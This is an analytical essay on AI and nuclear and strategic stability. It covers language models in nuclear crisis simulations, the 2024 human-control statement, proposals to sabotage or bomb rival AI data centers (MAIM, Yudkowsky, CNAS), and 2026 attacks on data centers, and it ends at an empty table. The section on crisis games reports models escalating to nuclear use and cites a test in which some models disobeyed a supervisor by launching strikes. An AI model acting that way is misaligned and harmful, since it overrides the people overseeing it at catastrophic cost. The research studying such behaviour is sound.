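Whether it makes sense to strike first depends on how likely an enemy attack seems and how much striking first would help. Suppose a leader rates being struck first as a loss of 100, striking first as a loss of 80 because the enemy would retaliate, and peace as zero. Striking first is then better only if the leader thinks an attack is more than 80 percent likely. If better counterforce weapons reduced the loss from striking first to 50, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. Each side can reason this way about the other, so one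 side's fear adds to the other's.

A threshold of 50 percent is still very high, and leaders will not come close to it outside a severe crisis. The danger is greater during a conventional war that a nuclear state is losing. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press argued that deterring nuclear use in such wars would become much harder. The think tank Defense Priorities describes a related worry that smaller nuclear states may "go early and go massively" for fear of losing their weapons. Ludvik quotes Lieber and Press's warning that if an enemy threatens to escalate, the stronger side's temptation to disarm it "may be powerful".

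A frightened government can act early without firing its weapons. It can send its launchers out of their garages, raise the alert level, or let lower-ranking officers launch if they lose contact with the capital. These steps make the weapons harder to destroy but also make an accident or an unauthorized launch more likely. In 2022 North Korea declared that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that can pass launch authority down the ranks after a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership.

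The historical record is somewhat reassuring. Ludvik notes that stronger powers have several times considered a disarming strike on a small nuclear state but never carried one out. He attributes this restraint to the threat of conventional retaliation, alliances, norms and geography. The United States also never attacked the Soviet submarines it was trailing. Leaders have evidently wanted more than a good chance of success before starting a nuclear war.

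### From a conventional or cyber attack to nuclear use

A war can also turn nuclear even if neither side planned to attack the other's nuclear weapons. One way this could happen is through an attack on systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, and some communication satellites carry orders for both kinds of forces. An enemy might attack these satellites just to win a conventional battle. But the US president would see only that the country was losing its ability to detect a nuclear attack or order a response, and a nuclear first strike might begin the same way.

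James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls this problem entanglement and analyzed it in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). The problem doesn't depend on AI, and there are already examples from wars. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, part of the system that detects incoming nuclear missiles.

Cyber operations are harder still to interpret. Spying on a command network requires much of the same access as shutting it down, so a victim who discovers an intrusion may not know which was intended. AI that finds software flaws faster would probably lead to more such intrusions.

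AI could also add new systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces. According to the Modern War Institute article, the US nuclear command network has an estimated 250-plus separate systems, and it is unclear how far AI-enabled conventional systems will become mixed up with them. If an army used the same servers to analyze missile warnings and pick conventional targets, an attack on the data center to stop the targeting would also damage the warning system. The attacker might not know that the servers were shared, because states keep such arrangements secret.

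The other way AI could upset deterrence is through nuclear doctrine, because both the United States and Russia keep open the option of answering some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances" in defense of the vital interests of the United States, its allies and partners. The administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first but decided against it, and it wanted nuclear weapons to deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects as well. The first Trump administration had been more specific in 2018, when it listed attacks on civilian infrastructure and on nuclear command or warning systems among the possible grounds for nuclear use.

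Putin approved a new version of Russia's nuclear doctrine in November 2024. It allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. For Russia itself, the previous version had required a threat to the existence of the state. The new version also allows nuclear use in response to hostile action against facilities that Russia needs for nuclear retaliation, which could include a cyberattack. Another condition is reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones are crossing the border in a mass attack.

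Read literally, Russia's nuclear doctrine would cover a large drone raid. Since the doctrine was issued, Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night, and in June 2025 it damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons. The doctrine lists cases in which Russia might use them but doesn't commit it to do so, and governments have an incentive to keep such lists long and vague because threats are easy to make. Even so, a state that plans to attack a rival's command network or AI infrastructure can't assume the response will be conventional.

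### Language models in nuclear crisis games

Leaders in a crisis may also get advice from AI, and researchers have tested what language models recommend. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run a fictional country for 14 turns. They tested five models, all long outdated, in ten games for each of three scenarios. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 took nuclear action in at most 0.21 percent of their moves. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm took nuclear action in about 7 percent of its moves.

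The small percentages are misleading because each game contained hundreds of moves. GPT-3.5's rate of 0.21 percent works out to an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, but others have since found similar behavior. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 test of 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

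The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

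At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude used tactical weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent (games in which a model played itself count twice). All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, but a rule that randomly escalates moves to imitate accidents turned its choice into all-out war. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions.

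GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game with one. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

Much of the escalation probably comes from the game's rules, which reward it. Each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins. Nuclear strikes use up military forces, but civilian deaths don't affect the score. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played. So the descriptions don't explain the differences between the models, but they may still have made all of them more aggressive.

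A larger test published in August 2026 gave much calmer results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, 76 of them on escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

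Payne's result differs from that of Jensen and colleagues partly because his 95 percent is a share of games, while their rates are shares of decisions. Games in his tournament averaged about 31 decisions. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9 percent of the time, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found, and its decisions were independent, it would choose nuclear use at least once in about 45 percent of games of that length. The rules of Payne's game are the most likely reason for the rest of the gap.

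GPT-5.2 was also tested in a third experiment, which allows a direct comparison. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for a single move in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it used nuclear weapons | What nuclear use achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | under 2 percent of escalation answers | nothing, since there was no score |
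| Payne | 64 percent of games | territory, if the other side escalated less |
| Touchent | 93 to 100 percent of runs | certain victory |

The same model looks restrained, aggressive or ruthless depending on the game. Language also affected the choices of at least some models. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Touchent used a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The models' moves in a game may therefore be a poor guide to what they would recommend in a real crisis.

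These experiments cannot show what a government would do. A president could lose their family and country in a nuclear war, and can consult allies, ask for more information or wait. The multiple-choice test left out most of those options, and none of the experiments gave people the same scenarios. Payne cites an earlier US–China war game in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts, but it didn't include nuclear weapons as an option. Armed forces would give a model their own instructions and documents, which could make its answers more or less aggressive.

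The experiments can test whether a model gives consistent advice, and the results are poor. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. An official who asked only once could not tell from one confident answer that another run might contradict it. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 percent), though this may partly reflect real differences in policy.

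### The 2024 statement on human control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some commitment of this kind, all except Israel and North Korea. Russia is one of the seven, although it is developing Poseidon, an underwater drone that would carry a nuclear weapon.

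Governments give up little by making this commitment, because none is known to want software to make this decision. The commitment also covers only the last step. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, cited in the Modern War Institute article, observes that terms such as "humans in the loop" are vague. They often leave open whether a person must also assess the early-warning data behind the decision.

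The military analyst Paul Scharre explained in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez why this step is hard to automate. There are no examples of a surprise nuclear attack on which to train a model, and nobody could check the model's estimates the way engineers can check a self-driving car. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in US blood banks. The officials in charge judged intelligence officers by how much they reported, so the officers fed the system worthless data.

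Even an accurate warning system would mostly give false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose it detects every attack and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, while the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million. Only about one alarm in a thousand would then be real. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five American missiles and correctly judged it false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. A president with less than ten minutes to decide might have little besides the system's estimate to go on, and could follow it without breaking any of the promises made in Lima.

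## 2023 to 2026: proposals to attack a rival's data centers

Proposals to attack a rival's data centers start from a fear of weapons that nobody has invented yet, while the fears about nuclear deterrence concern existing weapons that might become easier to find. If a state with far better AI than its rivals could soon design weapons that made their arsenals useless, they would have a reason to stop its AI project before it succeeded.

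### The claim of decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could set superhuman scientists and engineers to work on weapons. They expect this to produce better missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons, which might undo nuclear deterrence. Their argument depends more on the speed of invention than on any one weapon, because by the time a rival could copy a new weapon, the leader would be fielding the next one. Promises would not help much either, because an American assurance that its superintelligence was for peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

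Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in AI in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could become a long one if AI did all the research on its own successors, a process they call an intelligence recursion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has speculated about doing a decade's research in a year. At that rate, a country that started six months before its rival would be five years of ordinary research ahead when the rival started.

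That calculation treats research as the only bottleneck. AI researchers would still have to run experiments on a limited number of chips. Factories would have to build any new missile interceptor, and crews would have to test it, before it could protect anyone. Five extra years of research would probably yield much less than five years of progress in deployed weapons.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt the claim for three other reasons. AI may keep improving gradually, with no sudden jump that leaves everyone else behind. China could probably steal a finished model, since a model is a file. And nuclear states could harden their forces well enough to keep a second strike. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that even before the digital era, weapons spread quickly to other countries that could build them, and that software is easier to copy. RAND's *Running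 the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the competition to a marathon won by the country that uses AI most widely. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* likewise argues that strategic surprise depends on whether armed forces build AGI's applications into their capabilities.

The closest precedent for a monopoly on superintelligence is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin, and Soviet spies helped to end it. This counts against the idea that a country can control the world if it alone has a terrible weapon. The evidence is imperfect because the United States had only a few dozen bombs as late as 1948, and superintelligence might produce weapons far faster than 1940s factories did.

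A government could also act on the claim even if it is false. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Bypassing them could remove a chance for someone to question that assumption.

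### Yudkowsky's treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the best-known proposal to bomb data centers in *Time* magazine in March 2023. A widely signed open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought a pause that short was far too little. He expected a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone on Earth, so he wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs.

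Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 plan, governments would close all large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the compute anyone could use to train a model, with no exemption for armed forces. The cap would fall as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. When readers accused him of wanting to use nuclear weapons, he answered that he had meant conventional strikes.

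Yudkowsky was willing to bomb data centers to enforce the ban, not to help his own country win. The ban would have applied first to American companies, because they were training the largest models. If superintelligence kills everyone, including its builders, it makes no difference whose data center it comes from. This reasoning depends on the forecast of extinction, and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand would regard the same airstrike as a reckless act of war.

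Calling the strikes enforcement is also questionable, because a treaty binds only the states that join it and Yudkowsky's target was a state that had stayed out. The UN Security Council can authorize force against such a state, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto that, and the countries most likely to build the forbidden cluster are among them.

The strikes would also work only against large sites. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Enforcing that limit would require inspectors and police much more than strikes, because nine such chips fit in a spare room.

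### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They claimed that a form of deterrence already existed between the leading AI powers, and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In their account, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and so should hesitate to try.

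They describe two ways a rival's project could threaten a state. The project might succeed and give the rival overwhelming power, or the rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger even the rival's allies. In either case, the threatened state would prefer to intervene before the project was finished.

The interventions escalate in five steps. A state first spies on the project to learn how far it has got. It can then sabotage the project covertly, for example by having an insider or hacker corrupt a training run so that the damage looks like an ordinary fault. If that fails, it can attack openly through computer networks, perhaps shutting down the cooling or a nearby power plant. The fourth step is a missile or bombing attack on the data center, which is unlikely to be necessary, according to the paper. The last is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

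MAIM would require a rival's project to be visible and easy to damage, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it is both for now. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in huge buildings that give off a lot of heat and are hard to build underground. Security at most AI companies is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

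To keep these conditions in place, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on the order of steps on the escalation ladder, talk regularly about which projects they would find intolerable, and avoid armoring data centers in ways that look like preparation for a bid for AI dominance. They also want states to check each other's compute, perhaps with chips that report their location or AI systems that inspect data centers. They say a minimal version of MAIM needs no new treaty, but a more stable one would need verification and enforcement.

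*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians. This would also make an attack easier to order, since a leader unwilling to bomb a city might bomb a remote site. That is partly an advantage for MAIM, because threats deter only if the other side believes them, but it might put people living near the site in more danger.

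The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which both sides have a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state acts against a rival's AI project before the rival has attacked anyone, and the threat works only if the project could not survive. MAIM is meant to stop the rival from acquiring a weapon, whereas under MAD both sides may own the weapon but face retaliation if they use it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM's preventive approach with American attacks on Iran's nuclear program and present it as a temporary measure for a dangerous period, until states agree on something more stable.

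Wildeford and Delaney criticize the paper for blurring a prediction with a recommendation. The prediction is that states will sabotage threatening AI projects whatever anyone writes, and the recommendation is that they should keep their own projects open to sabotage. One can accept the prediction without accepting the recommendation. A defender of the paper replied beneath their article that AI projects are already vulnerable and that the paper advises keeping them so. The defender also counted stealing a model as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries, which suggests that MAIM could operate for years without anyone damaging a machine.

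### The CNAS report

On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. The press soon reported that he wanted to bomb Chinese data centers, but the report's executive summary does not mention missiles. On stopping a Chinese AGI project, the summary proposes only an exercise to explore what might justify American intervention and what form it could take. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops AGI first, and talking to China about AI.

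The body of the report does discuss military strikes, however. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes a passage in which Stokes considers sabotaging the leading state's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and suggests that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He then calls "kinetic attacks" with missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes another line from the report, that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions".

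At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that US agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Together, the report and his remarks amount to a call to plan for strikes that would be used only as a last resort. The headlines about bombing China were unfair to him, although governments mostly make such plans for actions they might take.

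Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for a strike. CNAS concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might fail. The report also raises the possibility that AGI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment. If so, the president could not easily tell when a strike had become the last resort.

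*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could become targets once another country had labeled them a strategic threat. According to the Canadian news site Chinese Press, William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, thinks it would be extremely reckless to attack data centers over what China might do with them, because the attack could start a war between two nuclear powers.

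The United States has a selfish reason to agree with them. It leads in AI, and the largest data centers in Epoch AI's ranking are American. If bombing the leader's data centers became normal, American sites would be the first to count as acceptable targets.

### When striking looks better than waiting

A simple model shows what someone has to believe to favor a strike. Let *q* be the chance that the rival's project would succeed if left alone, and *L* the loss if it does. Waiting then costs *q* × *L* on average. Let *s* be the chance that a strike stops the project, *w* the chance that the strike brings war, and *W* the cost of that war. Striking costs (1 − *s*) × *q* × *L*, because the project may survive, plus *w* × *W*. Striking therefore beats waiting when

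*s* × *q* × *L* > *w* × *W*.

Suppose the strike has a 50 percent chance of working, the rival has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, and the leader rates domination by the rival as a loss of 100 and war as a loss of 200. The left side is then 15, so the risk of war has to be below 7.5 percent. If the rival has only a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the risk of war has to be below 2.5 percent.

| Chance that the rival would succeed | Highest acceptable risk of war if war is twice as bad as domination | Highest acceptable risk of war if the two are equally bad |
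|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.5 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 percent | 7.5 percent | 15 percent |
| 60 percent | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| 100 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |

Nobody knows how likely war would be if the United States fired missiles at a data center in China, or China at one in Indiana, but an estimate below 7.5 percent is hard to defend. If the risk is above 25 percent, a leader who considers war twice as bad as domination by the rival should not strike, even if the rival is certain to succeed.

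The lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are easier to justify. If covert sabotage works only 20 percent of the time and the rival has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, sabotage is worthwhile as long as the risk of war is below 3 percent. States hack each other constantly without going to war, so keeping the risk that low seems achievable. Missiles that worked 90 percent of the time would raise the limit only to 13.5 percent and would almost certainly raise the risk of war by more than that.

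Yudkowsky's position corresponds to a much higher *L*. If the rival's success would mean human extinction and *L* is 1,000 instead of 100, the limit in the first example rises from 7.5 to 75 percent. He and Hartung therefore disagree mostly about *q* and *L*, and could reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed completely about the danger of war.

The model rests on the simplifying assumptions that a successful strike ends the project for good, that waiting carries no risk of war, and that the leader knows the probabilities. Critics of MAIM have concentrated on the last of these.

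### Observing a rival's progress

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that spies can count chips and photograph data centers but may miss progress that comes from better algorithms. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less hardware than its American competitors. The example gives the argument only limited support, because R1 roughly caught up with leading models, while a bid for dominance would have to pull far ahead of them. It's less clear that anyone could do that with little hardware.

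Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts too fast for spies to report. Work is spread over many companies and sites, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Finally, a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, so the rival can't tell monitoring from theft and has good reason to hide or lie about its work.

These problems can cause two kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack by mistake, or it might miss a new kind of model until it was too late. Suppose one large project in ten is a bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of the bids but wrongly flag 20 percent of the harmless projects. Out of 100 projects, they would flag 9 bids and 18 harmless ones, so a state that acted on every warning would attack two harmless projects for each dangerous one.

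Arnold fears that this uncertainty could lead each side to attack first because it expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough. The same reasoning makes vulnerable nuclear missiles dangerous, but the warning signs would be much harder to interpret than a missile launch.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that the transparency they propose would reduce it. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They are right that MAIM didn't create the uncertainty, but a false alarm does more harm when states have prepared their sabotage and consider it legitimate. A government without such plans might worry and wait for better information.

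### Dispersed computing

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attack would stop a determined state. The state could move training to other sites, rebuild what it had lost, put data centers underground or divide the work among many places. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these measures all take time and money, which would slow the project even if nobody attacked it.

Dispersing an AI training run makes it much harder to stop if each site could finish the run alone, but easier to interrupt if the run needs every site. Suppose a state has five sites and an attack on each has an independent 80 percent chance of working. If any one site could finish the run, the attacker has to destroy all five, and its chance of doing so is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If the run needs all five working together, destroying any one of them interrupts it, and the attacker is almost certain to manage that.

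The timing of an attack matters just as much, because training depends on very large sites. Once training is finished, the model's owner can copy it and hide the copies in other data centers or on a disk in a safe. An attacker could no longer destroy the model itself. It could still destroy the machines that run the model, and a state that wanted millions of AI researchers would need an enormous number of chips. An attacker would do best to strike before training finished, but that is also when it would know least about what the model could do.

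### Red lines

A state that threatens sabotage should make clear what its rival must not do. Wildeford and Delaney point out that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could move toward superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line. If a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without people, they think disruption would clearly be justified. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take longer, but add that inspections could help states set an earlier line if they are wrong.

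They also argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because everyone would notice a nationwide blackout. If a laboratory handed its research over to AI one task at a time, with a few people still signing the results, outsiders would have great trouble telling whether it had crossed the line. That makes it hard to meet Schelling's condition that a good limit be conspicuous and have no halfway point.

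### Retaliation

A state threatened with sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney argue that, given the 2018 US nuclear policy, a Chinese leader considering sabotage of an American project would have to take a possible nuclear response into account, and might conclude that American dominance was the lesser risk. They describe an alternative strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, hardens its data centers and conceals its progress. They admit this would be risky but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

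Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. Sabotage prevents a project from finishing, so it can work without retaliation by the saboteur and even if nobody finds out who did it. This is a good answer to the complaint that cyberattacks are hard to trace, but it doesn't address the danger that the victim will guess who was responsible and hit back. They also argue that racing for total dominance is itself an act of aggression, so sabotage would be self-defense. They expect opinion to shift toward this view as governments understand the stakes. Most governments now regard training a model as ordinary business and a missile attack on a data center as an outrage. Armed forces did attack data centers in 2026, but in wars already under way.

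Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a different problem with deterrence. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. If sabotage works half the time, a project with a 30 percent chance of success still has a 15 percent chance under attack, compared with none if the state gives up. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still slow the project down and push it toward less dangerous methods. They could have added that a state is better off stopping voluntarily than being sabotaged, because it keeps billions of dollars' worth of data centers that it can use for something else.

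### Resilience as an alternative

Some RAND researchers would rather make AI projects more resilient to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry able to continue through an attack, which would give rivals less reason to launch one. The proposal draws on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

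The resilience strategy directly contradicts MAIM, although both sides appeal to the Cold War. Nuclear strategists wanted to protect missiles but came to accept that cities were vulnerable, because a state whose cities are at risk behaves more carefully. MAIM treats a rival's data centers like cities, expecting the threat to them to restrain the rival, while the resilience strategy treats them more like missiles, whose weakness invites attack.

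The analogy with missiles seems closer in a crisis, since an attacker would be trying to remove a source of military power before its owner could use it. But if AI does bring a decisive advantage, resilience has a serious flaw, because it protects the project that everyone else fears. A rival that can no longer sabotage that project might attack something else or start a war earlier. Resilience is safest if AI brings only a modest advantage, but in that case rivals would have little reason to bomb a data center.

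### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad, with sixteen 2,000-pound bombs. Iraq had not yet started the reactor up, and all eight planes returned home. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Supporters of preventive strikes still cite it as a success because Saddam Hussein never got a nuclear weapon.

Scholars who have studied Iraq's program are more skeptical of the value of attacking the Osirak reactor. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb, because French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert material. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that Iraq had no organized weapons program before the attack and started a secret one afterward. The attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult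 technical path, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program.

Her findings show a weakness in the strike model, which assumes that a successful strike reduces the rival's chance of success to zero. If it only reduces that chance to *r*, the benefit is *s* × (*q* − *r*) × *L*. In the first example, a strike that cuts the rival's chance from 30 to 20 percent is worthwhile only if the risk of war is below 2.5 percent, a third of the original limit. If the rival responds by trying harder and *r* rises above *q*, the strike does harm even with no risk of war.

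A state whose AI data center was bombed might react as Iraq did, by spending more and hiding the work better. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that large clusters of chips are too big and hot to hide. Iraq's secret program gives some reason to doubt this. One of its main methods of enriching uranium used giant electromagnets and a great deal of electricity, yet Western intelligence did not recognize it until after the 1991 war. But the world has watched data centers much more closely in the 2020s than it watched Iraqi industry in the 1980s, and a gigawatt cluster uses far more power than Iraq's magnets did.

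Other cases give more support to preventive strikes. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Israel did not acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, and nobody rebuilt it. The silence probably helped, because it let Syria's government do nothing without looking weak. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that sabotage can work without anyone claiming it, although a government could hide a corrupted training run more easily than a destroyed building.

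The Iranian example in their essay now looks weaker. The United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites in June 2025, and eight months later it was at war with Iran again. A government that strikes once may have to keep striking, and each strike risks war. If the risk is 5 percent per strike, three strikes carry a combined risk of about 14 percent.

Iraq was also unusually safe to attack in 1981. It was already fighting Iran, which had bombed the same site the year before without doing much damage, and it could do little to retaliate against Israel. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons at the time of these attacks. China has several hundred and the United States several thousand, so the harm from a war with the victim, which is the easiest value to estimate for Osirak, changes the most when the target is a data center in either country.

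## 2026: attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Iran, Ukraine and Russia

Armed forces began attacking data centers to cut the enemy's communications, hurt its economy or retaliate for an earlier strike. NBC News counted 27 such attacks in 2026. Analysts were meanwhile debating whether one nuclear power should bomb another's data centers to stop superintelligence, but none of the attackers is known to have claimed that it was stopping a bid for AI dominance.

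### The Gulf and Iran

In early March 2026, in the first days of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain, all owned by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. According to Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Amazon told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings, disrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water ruined more equipment.

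Soon after the strikes, Emily Harding wrote in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* that the damage was moderate but the disruption extensive, affecting banks and consumer services. The damage later turned out to be worse. In September Amazon said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites. Most customers had used backups to resume work in other regions. Amazon can replace the servers, but data with no other copy is probably lost permanently. A customer that kept its main copy at one of the Emirati sites and its backup at the other could have lost both.

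On March 11 an American or Israeli strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its regular army. Harding reports that the strike disrupted soldiers' pay. This disruption was unrelated to AI, but it is the clearest military effect of any data center attack in 2026.

The same day, a news outlet tied to the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE that Iran might attack. The sites belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, Nvidia and Oracle. Iran also threatened the regional offices of 18 American technology companies and the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, which is meant for OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets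 if the fighting resumed.

Stargate was first planned as a ten-square-mile campus, but by September the UAE was reportedly reviewing the project. If it is scaled down or moved, Iran will have set back an American AI project without hitting it. That would be closer to deterrence by threat of sabotage than anything the drone attacks achieved.

### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia destroyed a backup data center of Ukraine's government with a missile in February 2022, and in September 2026 it began a series of attacks on commercial data centers. The table combines the chronology in RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* (2026) with later reports. The Russian defense ministry is the only source for several entries.

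| Date in 2026 | Site | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
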